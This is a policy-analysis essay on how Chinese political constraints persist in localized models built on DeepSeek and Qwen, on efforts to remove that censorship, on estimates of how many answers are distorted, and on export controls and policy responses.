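Local and Chinese constraints can combine in one model, as in NurAI. The Malaysian company Zetrix built it on DeepSeek V3, with DeepSeek's help, to give advice in line with Islamic law. When Colville and colleagues asked in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country," the answer was balanced. When they misspelled "its" as "it's," the answer was that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times. Retraining had evidently made the official Chinese answer less likely without removing it.

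NurAI also justified Chinese positions in Islamic terms. In Malay, it said that supporting Taiwan's democracy went against an Islamic perspective that recognizes the One-China principle. When asked in Malay whether Xi Jinping was a dictator, it advised against judging people hastily. On some other sensitive subjects, its Malay and Indonesian answers were more balanced than its English ones. Colville and colleagues tested NurAI as a finished service, so they couldn't tell how much of this behavior came from the weights and how much from the host's instructions or the news articles NurAI drew on.

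They also found that a Singaporean model built on Qwen3 repeated official Chinese positions in some languages but not in others. They tested a quantized copy, with weights compressed to fit a smaller computer, and this compression can itself affect the answers.

### Softer answers about local governments

Retraining can also add political caution that the base model didn't have. In October 2025 Uganda launched Sunflower, a model for the country's languages that the nonprofit Sunbird AI developed with the government. *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*, published by Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, says Ugandans built Sunflower for Ugandans. When asked in Luganda what it was, the model responded that it was Alibaba's Qwen-3.

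China Media Project asked Sunflower each question three times in Luganda. Its answers about Taiwan's history were balanced, but others described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and firmly denied that Xi Jinping was a dictator. Sunflower's answers were also flattering about Uganda's politicians. Ugandan members of parliament set their own salaries, which are among the highest in the world. Qwen readily mentions that this is controversial, whereas Sunflower's answers stated that the salaries reflected hard work and helped attract talent.

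Someone may have trained Sunflower to protect the government. It's also possible that much of the available Luganda text comes from official sources, or that the example answers were just polite. China Media Project doesn't say which language it used with Qwen, and Qwen might be less critical in Luganda than in English. Asking both models the same question in both languages would help separate the effects of retraining and language.

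Colville and colleagues asked K2-Think, a version of Qwen retrained to improve its reasoning, about abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen. It gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and said the UAE denied any wrongdoing. An Emirati who asks in Arabic therefore gets the government's version, though the developers may not have intended this. Arabic text from state-controlled media could have produced the answer.

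These cases suggest that localization may not replace Chinese values with those of the local population. Sunflower gave its users some of Beijing's positions on China and something close to their own government's position on Uganda.

### Removing censorship on purpose

A developer that wants to remove censorship can train directly on the censored subjects. The best-known attempt is R1 1776, which the American AI search company Perplexity released in February 2025. By Perplexity's account, experts listed about 300 subjects that China censors, and the company used them to collect 40,000 prompts in several languages. It then retrained R1 on factual answers. It tested the result on more than 1,000 questions, with both people and language models judging whether the answers were evasive or sanitized. It also checked that the retraining had not weakened R1's reasoning and mathematics.

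Lin reviews work by other researchers who found the weights most associated with censorship and edited or removed them. Like retraining on factual answers, this reduced refusals without much loss of ability.

These results show that deliberate retraining works much better than relying on Japanese or Thai text to change the answers. But the developers mostly tested subjects they already knew about. A model that has learned to discuss Tiananmen Square might still give the Chinese government's official answer about religion or public art. Colville and colleagues found that versions of DeepSeek retrained not to refuse questions still guided readers toward the government's view, and that none of the attempts they examined had eliminated this slant entirely.

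Censorship removed by retraining can also return when a model is compressed. Colville and colleagues cite a study by Can Rager and others of a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776, a model Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. It became censored again after quantization, which compresses a model by rounding its weights. The rounding may have erased small changes made by the retraining. Anyone who tests the full model and then gives customers a compressed copy should repeat the test on that copy.

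Most companies have less reason than Perplexity to try to remove a DeepSeek model's bias toward the Chinese Communist Party. The Jamestown Foundation notes that some firms that deployed one tried, sometimes without success, while others didn't try.

### One recipe, two base models

None of these studies retrained a Chinese and an American model in the same way and compared the results. That experiment would show whether the base model's politics survive. Suppose a developer retrains Qwen and Gemma with identical local text, example answers and preference training. If $B$ is the share of answers with official Chinese framing before retraining and $D$ is the share afterwards, the share of the original gap that survives is

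$$S=\frac{D_{\text{Qwen}}-D_{\text{Gemma}}}{B_{\text{Qwen}}-B_{\text{Gemma}}}$$

As a made-up example, if Qwen falls from 40% to 15% and Gemma stays at 5%, the gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 10, so about 29% of it remains. Gemma's results would also show any bias that the local text had added to both models. Ito and Takaguchi's comparison with Llama can't show this because the Llama models they used had not been retrained for Japan.

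AI Singapore has accidentally come close to running the experiment of giving two different base models the same retraining. SEA-LION v4 exists in both Gemma and Qwen versions, but *OpenSeal* reports that the Gemma version received about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages and the Qwen version about 100 billion in seven. Version 4.5 comes closer, because *Announcement_2026 05 20* (Montalan, 2026) reports that both of its models learned from the same regional instruction dataset. But the Qwen model has 27 billion parameters and the Gemma model is far smaller, so a difference in their political answers could be due to size.

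A proper test would compare two models of similar size retrained with the same teacher, once with a Chinese teacher and once with an American one, because a Qwen teacher could restore what the local text had removed. Another pair should start from the finished assistants instead of the pretrained models. Testing after every step, including merging and quantization, would show where the official answers disappear or return.

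The questions should be in the local language, English and Chinese, and include both harmless questions and requests that any developer might refuse. People who don't know which model wrote an answer should judge whether the answer is a refusal, leaves out important facts or favors a government.

This would be affordable for a national AI program. AI Singapore's smaller v4.8 model needed 32 GPUs (specialized chips used to train AI) for about 114 hours of further pretraining, then 72 GPUs for an initial 12 hours of later training. That is roughly 4,500 GPU-hours, or about $14,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, excluding staff and failed runs. Finding native speakers who know enough about China to judge the answers might well be harder than paying for the computers.

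## What this implies for alignment norms worldwide

Access denial could distort almost none of the affected users' answers or about one in 360, depending mainly on how many people switch to a Chinese model and how often they ask about subjects its developer constrains. The estimate is crude because nobody has measured some of the inputs, but it helps show which policies would make a difference.

### From a million requests to distorted answers

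Suppose people who can't use an American model make a million requests to whatever they use instead. The number of answers that Chinese political constraints distort is then

$$N = 1{,}000{,}000 \times m \times p \times c \times d \times r$$

where *m* is the share of requests that denial moves to a Chinese model, *p* is the share of those that are political, and *c* is the share of political requests on subjects that Chinese developers constrain. The last two inputs are *d*, the share of answers on those subjects that the original model distorts, and *r*, the share of the distortion left after retraining.

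| Input | Low case | Requests left | High case | Requests left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m*, moved to a Chinese model | 1% | 10,000 | 40% | 400,000 | Assumed, guided by usage data |
| *p*, political | 3.3% | 330 | 5.8% | 23,200 | Measured |
| *c*, on constrained subjects | 1% | 3.3 | 20% | 4,640 | Assumed |
| *d*, distorted | 10% | 0.33 | 60% | 2,784 | Measured, on questions chosen for being sensitive |
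| *r*, left after retraining | 17% | 0.06 | 100% | 2,784 | Low case measured; high case assumes no retraining |

In the low case, about one request in 18 million gets a distorted answer. An excluded country that sends 180 million requests a week (1% of ChatGPT's volume in July 2025) would get about ten distorted answers a week in the low case and about 500,000 in the high case.

The 1% figure for switching is based on the June 2026 order, which produced no clear net move to Chinese models on OpenRouter. The 40% figure is close to Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's share in Russia and Cuba. It is probably too high, because it assumes that nearly all of those users would otherwise have chosen an American model.

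The political share comes from *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), which classified 4.3 million public conversations with chatbots. In the largest collection, which came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to share their data, 3.3% of conversations were political, with regional figures ranging from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in Sub-Saharan Africa. These users aren't a random sample, and Zu counted a whole conversation as political if any message in it was. The definition also includes conversations about government services, such as how to claim a benefit. These made up almost a fifth of the political conversations, and a Chinese developer has little reason to constrain them.

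A 1% share for constrained subjects would cover little beyond Taiwan, Tiananmen Square and Xinjiang. A 20% share would add many questions about elections, protests and human rights in other countries, where CEIAS found that official Chinese rhetoric sometimes appeared. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* gives some reason to prefer the lower end. In its experiments, which changed only the country in a political request, Chinese models refused much more often when the country was China. A Kenyan who wants help organizing a march in Nairobi is therefore less likely to run into these limits than someone planning one in Shanghai.

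The inputs for distortion and retraining don't measure quite the same thing. The 10% and 60% are the lowest and highest refusal rates that Pan and Xu found among Chinese models. CEIAS instead measured slanted framing, which averaged 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin on the most sensitive topics. The 17% is the share of refusals and stock reservations that remained in Japanese models, some of which still gave Beijing's position on Taiwan. If retraining removes refusals more easily than framing, 17% is too low for slanted answers. The estimate also doesn't account for answers that an American model would have refused or slanted itself.

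Switching changes the result most, by a factor of 40 between the two cases. The share on constrained subjects changes it by a factor of 20, distortion and retraining by about six each, and the political share by less than two. But the range for switching is so wide partly because the two cases describe different kinds of denial. For lasting exclusion alone, switching might reasonably range from 10% to 40%, and the share on constrained subjects would then change the result most. Researchers could measure that share with fairly little effort by searching the conversations Zu used.

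### China's draft export controls

The estimate assumes Chinese models stay available. On 16 October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A large model would be restricted if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten most capable. Restricted models would need an export license, and companies could not export models trained on China's "core data" at all, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

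The draft restricts open-source releases much less. China's commerce ministry said these would get automatic licenses and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but the rules wouldn't restrict their open versions, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the threshold but gets no such exemption because it is closed. Within a week of the announcement, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish and license their models abroad.

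Many developers who retrain Chinese models start with models far below these limits. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Qwen3-32B, the base for Russian and Singaporean models, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7% of the threshold.

The draft also leaves Chinese companies free to serve foreigners through websites, apps and APIs. They would need a license to install a restricted model in a foreign government ministry's data center, though China's commerce ministry offers easier terms for models on their own clouds abroad. If Beijing later stopped licensing open releases, foreigners could lose access to new weights but keep the hosted services. That would make Chinese political constraints harder to escape, because users can't retrain a hosted model or turn off its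 filters.

Chinese officials have considered going further. In July, they talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne. But strict limits would conflict with a State Council directive, cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence." The government could compromise by publishing older models and keeping the newest at home. The commerce ministry has already said it will take outdated technologies off the control list.

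### Bans by importing countries

The Trivium China Podcast pointed out that Beijing may limit the spread of China's open models abroad while Washington limits their use in the United States. Other governments had already restricted DeepSeek in early 2025. Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, Australia barred its products from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads of its app for about two months.

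These measures mostly dealt with data going to China. An Italian company could still run DeepSeek's weights, which reflect its political training, on its own servers. A ban on the app therefore protects users' data more reliably than it changes the answers they get.

The House committees' November report goes beyond the app and recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley reported. The report's company examples suggest that a wider ban would be expensive but change few political answers. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American servers to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Few of those exchanges are likely to involve political topics such as Tiananmen Square. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and expects replacing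 one embedded in a larger system to take six months.

### Where users would go next

A company that lost access to new Chinese models could keep using the copies it had. Once those became outdated, it would probably look for another model it could download, since that option was much of the Chinese models' appeal.

Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo may be good enough for a company sorting support tickets, but less so for one selling a coding tool.

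France's Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, according to The Next Web. The model might suit a European ministry that wants neither an American nor a Chinese supplier. But its trillion parameters need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each, compared with 32 gigabytes for Qwen3-32B. Mistral also had the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's July index, so users who switched from a Chinese model would not necessarily get a more safety-conscious developer.

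Many governments would prefer a domestic model, but most domestic models are built on someone else's. A national program that lost access to new Qwen models would probably switch to another base model, as AI Singapore has done several times.

### Who would decide a model's values

| What people use | Who sets most of its values | Who can change them locally |
|---|---|---|
| American hosted service | Developer | Legislators can require omissions or block it |
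| Chinese hosted service | Developer, under Chinese rules | Legislators can require omissions or block it |
| Chinese open weights | Developer, partly under Chinese rules | Localizer and host |
| American or European open weights | Developer | Localizer and host |
| Domestic model trained from scratch | Domestic developer, often with government funding | The same developer, and legislators |

Open weights give a country's developers and hosts the most influence, and its legislators can regulate those companies directly. But a law can more easily require a chatbot to omit something than to explain it well. A parliament could quickly ban chatbots from insulting the king, but getting a good answer about Taiwan takes suitable training text and people who can judge the result.

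Norms on everyday subjects would probably converge, because many national models are built on the same few base models and developers train on output from each other's models. Models in several countries may give much the same answer about how much money a daughter should send her parents. If China withheld its weights, even more countries would start from American models, and the defaults of those models would spread further.

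China and the US also show signs of converging on how AI models should handle dangerous requests. The Chinese draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, reflecting much the same fear that led the US government to restrict Mythos. AsiaOne reported that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. Even if they agree on what models should refuse, they may be unable to enforce it in open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

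Alignment norms are more likely to diverge between countries on political questions, because each government cares most about answers about itself. Political constraints can also accumulate in a single model, as they seem to have in Uganda's Sunflower.

Rival alliances could deepen the division. China has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, which many analysts see as a competitor to the American-led Pax Silica, according to Lim and Wen. China's commerce ministry promises the organization's members easier access to controlled technology. If each alliance supplied only its own members, countries in different alliances would build on different base models. Openly released models make this split less likely, since a country can download them without joining either alliance.

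### Policies and the steps they would change

American open-weight releases would mainly reduce the share of requests that move to Chinese models. If half the people who would have switched to a Chinese model chose an American one instead, the high estimate would fall from about 2,800 distorted answers per million to 1,400. Ergo is an early test of whether an American developer can offer what buyers like about Chinese models.

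The American AI export program would try to change the same step. Created by a July 2025 executive order, it promotes packages that combine chips, models and applications. This could help in Kenya or Indonesia, where American companies can sell but often lose on price. It would do little in Russia or Cuba, where exclusion seems to change which models the most people use. Sudden restrictions also make the packages harder to sell. After the June order, Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, said the industry was "kind of frozen in place" as it waited for a more coherent policy, according to Axios. A promise not to withdraw a model without notice, except in an emergency, might persuade more foreign buyers than a subsidy would.

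Giving vetted users abroad access to restricted models would reduce the initial number of denied requests. If these users made 30% of the requests and asked the same questions as everyone else, the estimate would fall by 30%. But they would probably ask different questions, because a government would vet banks, hospitals and security teams, which mostly use AI for work, and leave out the students who ask about history. The policy is therefore easier to justify as a way to help defenders find software flaws than as a way to influence which values people encounter.

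Disclosing the base model would affect the last step, retraining. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner warn that companies can rename a model and build it into other products without revealing its origin. This makes a model harder to find than the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove from American networks, because inspectors could find a radio on a cell tower. With a label, a school or ministry would know which political questions to test before it bought a product. If every buyer then insisted on retraining that worked as well as the Japanese average, the high case would fall to about 470 distorted answers per million.

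Relying on labels is optimistic, because a label doesn't remove a model's defaults and many buyers would ignore it. The label would also have to name the models that wrote the training examples or scored the answers, since a product built on Google's Gemma can be trained using Qwen. But disclosure takes little effort, and it would help people who never lost access to an American model, such as pupils who don't know their homework app runs on Qwen. It should also cover American base models, so that a ministry in Jakarta can check for American defaults.
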